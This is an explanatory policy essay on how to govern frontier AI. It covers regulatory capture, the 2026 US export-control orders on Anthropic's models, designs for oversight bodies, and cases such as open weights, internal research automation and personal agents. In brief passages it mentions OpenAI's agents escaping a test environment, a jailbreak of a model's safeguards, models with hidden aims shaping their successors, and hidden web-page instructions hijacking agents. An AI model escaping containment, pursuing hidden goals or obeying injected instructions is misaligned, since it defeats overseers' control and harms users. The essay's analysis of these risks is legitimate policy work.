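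A law that exempts small companies can still burden them. Many build their products on a large developer's model and would pay more for it, or wait longer, if the developer had to delay a release. Differing state laws may also add legal work. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), an industry group's survey, 69 per cent of voters thought a single national standard was important so that AI start-ups could compete with bigger companies. But the question combined a popular aim, helping start-ups compete, with a disputed way of achieving it, a single national standard. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a national law that replaced them would save the largest developers far more work than it would save a start-up.

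Developers who release their models openly cannot meet some duties, however much they spend. A law that required every developer to monitor users, suspend accounts or withdraw a model would in effect ban open release. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. This limit is sensible because excusing a small open developer from paperwork endangers few people, whereas an open release cannot be reversed, so skipping tests for dangerous abilities would put the whole public at risk.

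## Whether government would do better than companies

A law can spare small developers and still do more harm than good if the officials who apply it judge AI systems badly. Under this principle, companies' failure to govern themselves justifies regulation only if the regulation a government could actually provide would do better. Externalities and competition can lead a company to release a model it should have held back, but an official would not necessarily have made the right decision.

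### The nirvana fallacy

The economist Harold Demsetz made the classic case for this comparison in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in research because it is risky, and that the government or another body outside the profit system should therefore finance it. Demsetz objected that Arrow had taken what he called the "nirvana" approach, comparing real markets with an ideal without asking whether real governments came any closer to it.

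Demsetz found three fallacies in comparing existing institutions with an ideal one. The first, "the grass is always greener", is to infer from the faults of one institution that another must be better. The second, the "free lunch", is to ignore what the alternative costs. Arrow had treated the lack of markets for trading certain risks as a failure, and Demsetz answered that such markets may be missing because they would cost more to run than they are worth. The third is to judge an institution by how it would work if people were different, for instance if they never became careless after buying insurance.

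Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds all three in proposals for AI. Supporters of licences and audits point out that companies pursue profit, but often fail to show that officials, who have less expertise and react more slowly, would handle the same risks better. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid so many outputs that, in Zhang's view, they demand zero risk, and as a result chatbots keep refusing to answer users. Proposals to make chatbots tell the truth set a standard that people have never met.

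The same test applies to companies. Zhang compares real governments with an ideal market when he writes that AI companies will keep making their systems safer "under sufficient market forces". He also thinks self-regulation works best where users can see the improvement, but users can't see how well a company guards its model weights or controls its internal agents.

A regulator can fall far short of the ideal and still be worth having. Suppose bad decisions by frontier companies would do $100 billion of expected harm a year under self-governance, and regulation would cost $35 billion a year in delays and expenses. Regulation would do better than self-governance if it prevented more than 35 per cent of the harm, so even a regulator that failed to prevent 60 per cent of it would be worth having.

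A regulator may also help even if it knows less than the company, because most proposed rules add a second check to the company's own. If a company misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and a regulator that tests independently misses half, only 5 per cent get past both. But if the regulator relies on the company's test results, it will make the same mistakes, and the second check adds only cost. A company might also test less carefully because it expects the regulator to catch its errors.

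### Knowledge and staff

A regulator of frontier AI would need to understand training data, reinforcement learning methods and safety tests. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that much of this knowledge either is a trade secret or exists only in the heads of the companies' staff.

However, companies also fail at what they know best. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI itself ran and that nobody was better placed to secure. Knowing a system well helps only if the company also has good reason to spend time and money acting on that knowledge. If the government has an advantage, it comes from its incentives and its classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers.

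The US government's main source of expertise on frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress allocated it $10 million in 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. Representative Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

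Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. If CAISI spent its whole $15 million budget on salaries at that level, it could employ 60 people, with nothing left for computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told Congress that CAISI could use more money and that experts in testing can easily earn more elsewhere (FedScoop). By comparison, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, has a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees.

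These figures count strongly against giving CAISI broad licensing power now. They are weaker evidence about what a government could do, because Congress chose the budget. Other governments are also building expertise. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

Expertise also has to reach the people who make decisions and, where it is safe, the public. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. An agency that tests models well but can't publish the results does little to help outsiders judge whether companies keep their promises.

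### Regulatory capture

Even an expert regulator may serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidise firms, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and help to fix prices, and firms offer politicians votes and money in return. In one test, he found that American states in the early 1930s tended to set higher weight limits for lorries where farms used many of them, and lower limits where lorries competed most closely with railways.

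The public rarely resists rules that benefit a company at the public's expense, because each person loses too little. If a rule moves $1 from each of 300 million people to one company, the company can spend tens of millions of dollars lobbying for it and still profit, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save a dollar.

An AI company might want a licence requirement that excludes its rivals, or it might want no binding rules at all. The clearest evidence from 2026 shows companies resisting rules. On 21 May, President Trump was due to sign an order under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies their best models up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated the text for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump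 to back off AI executive order* (2026), and Trump withdrew it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, note that a few calls were enough to stop the order even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority. The version Trump signed on 2 June shortened the maximum period to 30 days, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* explains.

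This shows that a few executives had remarkable access, but the industry was not united. Its campaign money is also divided. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards.

Companies can also influence regulation by defining the problem. Google has proposed a special regulator for the national security risks of frontier models and wants existing law to handle most other harms. Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem.

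Regulatory capture is a weaker argument for self-governance than it first appears, because a company that governs itself already controls its own rules. A captured regulator is worse than none if it gives companies new powers, such as the ability to exclude competitors, or if it leads the public to believe falsely that somebody is checking the companies. Thomas adds that technology companies already lobby in private, and that a formal process with public comment would at least expose their influence. He doubts that frontier developers could use compliance costs to keep rivals out, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars.

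### The interventions of summer 2026

The US government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July 2026 is the best evidence so far of how it uses power over frontier models. It acted quickly and effectively, but it gave little explanation and its legal authority was doubtful.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). It had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

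The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with outside groups and the American and British governments, so if the jailbreak was serious, the government's testers had missed it too.

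Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's tests of Fable seem to have had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

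Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the department cited. A 2018 statute authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had regularly sent such notices by letter to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law journal Just Security.

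Lawyers doubted that either ground was enough. The regulation concerns particular countries, yet the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology changes hands. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and that the regulations do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

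On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

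Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 government-approved companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official cited Trump's order of 2 June, which bars mandatory licensing of AI models.

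Yet Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Companies can't easily refuse a request from an official who can impose export controls the same evening. For a few weeks, the United States had something close to a licensing system for frontier models, without a statute, published criteria or a dedicated appeal process.

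An official who wanted to punish a company for its politics could send the same kind of letter. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a suspicion that senior officials pick favourites for personal and political reasons. The evidence does not show that this happened to Anthropic, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the government was not simply singling Anthropic out. But because the government gave no detailed reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sound or motivated by a grudge. Allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and European politicians saw the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American technology.

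These events also change the comparison that Demsetz's principle requires. Companies were not free to govern themselves even without a federal statute, so the realistic alternative to a licensing statute, at least for models with serious hacking ability, may be more private letters and phone calls.

### Six designs that share the work

Several proposals try to combine the government's authority with private expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let private bodies certify developers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*,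 Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis calls for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan with Amodei's proposal for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration and Sam Altman's for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who pays the assessor | Who can stop a release | Where it can fail |
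|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private governance | Competing private bodies that the government authorises | The developer | Nobody, though an uncertified developer gets no protection from lawsuits | Developers stay out or choose the laxest body |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | The government sets outcomes, and private regulators choose methods | The developer | A private regulator, by withholding approval | The government can't tell whether the private regulators' tests work |
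| Google's FARO | An industry-funded body under a federal veto | The developer | Nobody in advance at first, since developers vouch for themselves | Auditors approve a company for following a weak policy |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first, and later the body | The voluntary stage never ends |
| Amodei's agency | The agency | Industry, government or both | The agency, from the start | The agency lacks experts or serves political ends |
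| Altman's international body | A forum led by the United States | Member governments, if it follows the IAEA | The forum, by denying access to models and markets | Countries refuse to join or distrust its leader |

Under Ball's plan, private bodies would certify AI developers, and a certified developer would not be liable in tort when customers misuse its models. The government could authorise several certifiers, which would compete on cost, standards and methods. To keep them from competing on leniency, the government could withdraw a certifier's authority after a serious failure, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. Thomas replies that this threat gives developers little reason to watch one another if a certifier has only a few members. Protection from liability also matters little to a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe anyway.

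Regulatory markets would make private oversight compulsory. The government might require that a model give no significant help to an amateur weapon-maker, and each private regulator would decide how to test for that. According to Thomas, the government could confirm that the tests were valid only by developing and running its own, so it would still need the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without. That objection is strong for rare catastrophes, because even a poor regulator may go years without one. It would be weaker for frequent harms such as fraud, because the government could compare the regulators' results. Some legislators have taken up related ideas. California's SB 813 would license "independent verification organizations", and *The Great American AI Act* (Obernolte, 2026) included audits by similar bodies.

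Under a self-regulatory organisation, developers can't choose between rival certifiers because they all have to join the same body. FINRA does this job for American brokers, and those it punishes can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to the courts. FINRA can also change its rules quickly. Minor changes take effect on publication, though the Commission has 60 days to reverse them, and larger ones often take a few months. Thomas proposes the same arrangement for AI. A new federal agency would have the final say, because the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body.

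FINRA's record is mixed. Bernie Madoff ran a huge fraud for years in an industry FINRA supervised, and it set up a whistleblower office only afterwards. Thomas thinks that about a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than over 3,000 brokerage firms. But they would also be harder to discipline. Customers of an expelled broker can go to thousands of others, whereas expelling a leading AI developer might disrupt hospitals, banks and the government. Like the nuclear industry's INPO, an industry body for AI would probably need a regulator behind it willing to act.

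Google's FARO would pay market salaries, employ people with security clearances and have a board of independent directors and industry representatives. At first, audit firms would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework, and developers would vouch for their own compliance before releasing a significantly new model. The auditors would see a predefined set of documents and send their report only to FARO, and the company could correct problems before the report was finished. Confidentiality protects security secrets, but the public might never learn that a company had broken its promises as a result. Google expects stricter audits once FARO has agreed on technical standards.

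Under Hassabis's plan, the body would test the models themselves. Developers would submit them up to 30 days before release. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and keep some secret so that companies could not train models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, models would have to pass before entering the American market, including open-weight and foreign ones. The body could even coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis hoped it would be running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

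Someone must decide when the plan's voluntary stage ends. If the companies on the board can postpone that decision, the developers that most need review may never undergo it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also argues that companies will press for any pre-release test to finish quickly. She suggests instead assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter, which would also cover models that a company uses but never releases.

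**Public authorities.** Amodei's agency could block dangerous models from its first day. Of the six designs, it would have the clearest authority but would also be the most exposed to the weaknesses of government, because it would need scarce experts and would answer to the same politicians who improvised in June. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would give the decision to a judge, which would reduce the danger of political misuse but make a model harder to stop.

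Altman's forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. No national agency can regulate a laboratory abroad, so the forum would address a gap. However, the June order gave other countries a reason to fear depending on a forum led by the United States. A country that could build its own frontier models would also have less to lose by staying out.

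The companies' positions still differ a good deal. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues found in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026) that OpenAI wants to build up CAISI as the government's main testing body but has not addressed whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. In 2023, Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them. Meta rejects review before release and would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

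### Who chooses the assessor

In most of these designs, developers pay their own assessors. This seems to recreate the conflict of interest that outside assessment is meant to remove, because an assessor that fails a client may lose the next contract.

The danger comes mainly from letting companies choose who supervises them. Brokers pay for FINRA, but they can't switch to a more lenient supervisor, so FINRA doesn't lose their fees by being strict. A developer would have much more influence over certifiers it could choose among, as in Ball's proposal, or over an auditor it hired itself, as in Google's. Compulsory fees don't remove every conflict of interest, because the industry may still control seats on the supervisor's board.

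In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment in which they changed this system for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

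The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It also relied on a measurement that someone else could repeat, and a model's ability to help a terrorist is harder to measure that way. But it suggests that private assessors can be honest if their clients don't control their income. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic's June framework included random assignment and had more detailed safeguards for assessors' independence than the other four companies' proposals.

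### Whether the principle justifies doing nothing

Demsetz's principle can become an excuse for permanent inaction. An agency learns to regulate partly by regulating, so a legislature that gives an agency no duties until it is competent may wait forever. Opponents of regulation could also underfund an agency and then cite its weakness as a reason not to trust it.

In the earlier example, regulation was worthwhile if it prevented more than 35 per cent of the harm. Suppose a new agency prevents 20 per cent in its first year and improves by 10 percentage points with each year of practice. It produces a net loss of $15 billion in the first year and $5 billion in the second, then a net benefit of $5 billion in the third and $15 billion in the fourth. It breaks even after four years and brings a growing benefit after that, but a legislature that looked only at the first year would not create it.

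The fair comparison is therefore with an agency the government could build before the danger arrives. An opponent can still object that the improvement is a guess, and that some agencies stay bad for decades. The legislature can reduce that risk by letting the agency practise before it can block anything. Suppose the agency spends two years testing models and publishing its findings, at a cost of $2 billion a year, and learns as much as it would have by regulating. It would then start regulating at 40 per cent, and those two years would have cost $4 billion instead of the $20 billion net loss from regulating badly. The agency may learn less from testing than from making real decisions. Companies also might not cooperate with an agency that has no power over them, so it would at least need a legal right to examine their models.

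Experience would not stop officials from misusing a regulatory agency for political ends. An agency that became good at blocking AI models would be more useful to an official with a grudge. A legislature should therefore set the criteria for blocking a model, require the agency to give reasons and establish a route of appeal before granting it the power to block.

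## Four cases where the principles conflict

Even with a competent agency, a legislature has to decide which activities the agency should control, and the principles sometimes support opposite decisions. In December 2026, governments and companies face decisions about four activities on which the principles conflict: publishing a powerful model's weights, using AI to automate a company's own research, looking for weaknesses in encryption, and selling personal agents. Research could settle the factual part of each disagreement but not the part about values.

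### Publishing the weights of a highly capable model

A rule could require developers to get outside approval before publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. The main reason for such a rule is that a developer cannot take the weights back once it has published them. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and on again in June 2026 only because it had not published the weights.

The technology industry argued against such restrictions in Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which warned of "premature restrictions". Software developer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed it by early August. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models, and thinks the worry about such limits is reasonable after what happened to Fable. Axios' *Big Tech lines up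 in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed.

The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that open models let a business or university adapt AI to its own needs without depending on one supplier, that competition spreads the gains, and that people defending computer networks need models as good as the attackers'.

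The last argument is the weakest against an approval rule, because vetted defenders can use a powerful model on the developer's servers, as some organisations did with Mythos. But they still need the developer's permission, and only publishing the model removes that need. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works for a product a company can recall, but published weights can't be recalled, so by the time harm was demonstrated it would be too late for a rule to help.

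Foreign models complicate the decision. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, blocking an American one protects almost nobody. If the Chinese model is some months away, the rule gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose open access to a new hacking ability does $2 billion of damage a month until defenders are ready, which takes eight months. Publishing the American model now would cost $16 billion. If the developer held it back and a foreign equivalent appeared after six months, the damage would last two months and cost $4 billion. The rule would save $12 billion, which a legislature would have to compare with six months of lost benefits from open use. If the foreign model appeared after one month, the rule would save only $2 billion.

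The government might also try to restrict Chinese models, but criminals would ignore the restriction. Leading American AI companies say they want those models to stay available. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asks whether they mean it.

Testing can help show how far behind foreign models are and whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release, but it can't determine how much danger to accept to keep a few companies from controlling the most capable systems. Someone who fears that such control would become permanent may see both publishing the weights and withholding them as irreversible.

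### Automating AI research inside a company

An approval rule for published weights would not cover a model its developer keeps for itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The most consequential internal use is in AI research, where a model can help to build its successors. A legislature could require outside approval before a company used a new model for that purpose.

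OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

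The 46 per cent figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents were doing. Even if agents had done 46 per cent of all the work instantly, people would still have had to do the rest, so research could have gone at most about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). If agents had done 90 per cent, the limit would have been ten times as fast.

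OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a September report, it wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless hoped for a slowdown.

Existing and proposed laws cover internal deployment unevenly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the EU AI Act, the California and New York laws, and the federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. One problem is deciding when the duties begin. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone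 outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without meeting the bill's requirements would never apply to a purely internal system. The EU AI Act applies to systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes most internal deployment, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question.

Internal models can also change every day, whereas the state laws require reports every three months and let the company decide which changes in between are large enough to disclose. If an ability improved by 2 per cent each week, the company might consider each change too small to report, but after 13 weeks the ability would have improved by about 29 per cent (1.02¹³ ≈ 1.29).

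Regulators also know little about the systems companies use internally. Customers, researchers and journalists notice problems in a public product, but they never see an internal one. Kwon and Casper add that companies often use internal versions trained to comply with any request, and may let them write experimental code or launch training runs. California receives summaries of the resulting risks but not the underlying test data. Outside tests have found gaps in company monitoring, so a legislature can't simply trust companies to supervise these systems themselves.

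Stix and colleagues worry that a model with hidden aims could influence the systems it helps to build, or that a company could gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed. They recommend that companies limit which staff can use the most capable systems, set up two internal oversight bodies, and share safety information with government agencies before internal use begins. Under the competition principle, though, a company will probably hesitate to adopt the expensive measures unless its competitors do too.

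The principle about company promises gives little guidance here, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is keeping its promises. Doubts about government competence count against an approval rule, since officials know less about internal research than about anything else the companies do. But their ignorance is also a good reason to require disclosure and give inspectors access.

Better measurements could show how much agents speed up research and whether people can still supervise them. The disagreement about values concerns whether the public may control how a private company does research before there is a product to sell. OpenAI partly accepts that the public may, writing that whether and how to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as human control. Other industries already work under such controls. Stix and colleagues reviewed dangerous fields, such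 as research on pathogens and toxic chemicals, and found restrictions on access and use inside the organisation.

### AI-found weaknesses in encryption

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages and payments secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer federal standards meant to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods.

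The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps to protect American ones, had asked for a pause in research that the statement did not mention. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complied, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive research and a right to see significant findings first, but could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

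Several principles favour some government control. A published method of attack can't be recalled, and the victims would include people who had never used an AI model. The government also has expertise in this field. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. Even Sam Altman said on a podcast that decisions about who sees such work belong to the government.

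But the NSA could benefit if repairs came late, because a flaw that exposes Americans' messages may also let the agency read foreign ones. None of the reports shows that it delayed repairs for that reason. It urged a rapid move to the newer standards, and VandeHei writes that its public warning came sooner than the companies expected. He also reports, however, that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders can't check whether a secret decision served the public or the agency.

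The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. She argues that confidence in a system comes from failed attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which gives her argument some support, though other laboratories may not yet have models as capable as theirs.

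Suppose replacing the vulnerable systems takes 12 months, and a hostile laboratory would discover the flaw on its own after eight. Publishing the method now would leave people exposed for 12 months, while keeping it secret would reduce that to four. After the twelfth month, secrecy would protect nobody. This supports delaying publication, but a pause in research needs a separate argument. A pause does nothing about flaws already found, and it may let an adversary find the next one first. Its main advantage is that it leaves less for spies to steal, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear such theft by China.

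The choice therefore depends partly on whether adversaries are more likely to steal a discovery or make it themselves. The size of the danger is also disputed. The NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate.

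No estimate of the danger would settle whether a government may leave its citizens exposed for a while to keep an advantage in spying. A legislature that opposed doing so could still use the NSA's expertise. The agency would assess each flaw, and a civilian body with no interest in exploiting it would decide when to disclose it.

### Personal agents

A personal agent, such as Meta's Muse, can use its user's accounts to send email, book travel and buy things. It may order the wrong shoes or spend too much on a hotel, but the user will usually notice, and a refund repairs most of the damage. Customers can also leave an unreliable provider, and the provider can correct a faulty agent on its own servers. Requiring a licence for every such agent would therefore be hard to justify on most of the principles.

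American law already forbids unfair and deceptive business practices and limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but these rules fit AI agents imperfectly. If a user has given an agent permission to use a card, the bank may argue that a mistaken purchase was authorised. A legislature could fix this by requiring the agent's provider to refund purchases that went outside the user's instructions. Officials would also have to enforce the rule, because hardly anyone will sue over $50.

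This approach can work even with a large number of users. Suppose 100 million people have agents that each make ten purchases a week, and one purchase in 100,000 goes wrong, at an average cost of $50. The agents would make 10,000 mistakes a week, and a large company could easily refund the $500,000 in losses.

Correlated failure, in which many agents go wrong at once for the same reason, is more serious. If instructions hidden in a popular web page made 1 per cent of those agents spend $500 each, the losses would reach $500 million in an afternoon, about as much as 19 years of ordinary mistakes. A company worth hundreds of billions could still pay, but a start-up probably couldn't. Money would also not fully repair the damage if the agents emailed private medical records to strangers or sent a flood of false bookings to a hospital that had never agreed to the agent's terms of service.

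The open-weights letter similarly warns that a few closed models create "single points of failure". Suppose each provider has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If everyone uses the same provider, there is a 5 per cent chance that a failure affects everyone. With ten equal and independent providers, the average share of users affected is still 5 per cent, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Competition provides this protection only if the agents run on different models. Ten companies that build on the same open-weight model may share its flaws, and each would have to install the repair separately.

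Consumer law, with a clearer refund rule, therefore seems to be enough for ordinary mistakes. For providers with many millions of users, a legislature could also require spending limits, a way to stop all agents quickly, and insurance against widespread failures. Researchers can test how often agents fail together, but how much risk adults should be free to accept for convenience is a question of values. That freedom doesn't extend to risks to the people their agents deal with.

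### Three ways to combine the principles

Someone who accepts several principles needs a way to decide what to do when they conflict. A legislature could regulate whenever any one principle supports regulation, regulate only when all of them do, or weigh them against one another.

| Proposed rule | Any one suffices | All are required | Principles are weighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before publishing dangerous weights | Yes | No, because it leaves power with a few companies | Yes, if the delay gives defenders enough time |
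| Approval before using a model for AI research | Yes | No, because the government lacks expertise | Only if the evaluators are good enough |
| Government power to halt encryption research | Yes | No, because the companies reported the flaws themselves | Probably not, though limits on publication are justified |
| Licence for every personal agent | Yes | No, because most harms are small and reparable | No |

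If any one principle is enough to justify regulation, nearly everything needs it, because nearly everything does some harm to outsiders. Requiring all of them leaves all four decisions to the companies. Suppose each of the eight principles gives the wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the others. If any one suffices, something that should be left alone has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent, chance of being regulated. If all are required, something that needs regulation has the same chance of being left alone. Real principles share assumptions, so their errors are not independent, but the first method still errs towards too much regulation and the second towards too little.

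Weighing the principles avoids both extremes, but a legislature can't do it by scoring each principle and adding the scores, because the same deaths might count once as harm to outsiders and again as irreversible harm. Government competence also differs from the other principles because it determines how much of the harm a rule would prevent. If *H* is the expected harm without a rule, *e* the share that the rule prevents and *C* the rule's cost, the net benefit is *eH* − *C*.

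Suppose internal AI research carries an expected harm of $20 billion a year. Requiring disclosure costs $0.1 billion and prevents 5 per cent of the harm, for a net benefit of $0.9 billion. Requiring approval costs $4 billion in delays. If approval with good evaluators prevents 30 per cent of the harm, its net benefit is $2 billion and it is the better rule. If it prevents only 20 per cent, its net benefit is zero and disclosure is better. A legislature that needed only one supporting principle would require approval in both situations, and one that needed all eight would require it in neither. Approval is better than disclosure only if it prevents more than 24.5 per cent of the harm, but if the expected harm were $100 billion, it would need to prevent only about 9 per cent.
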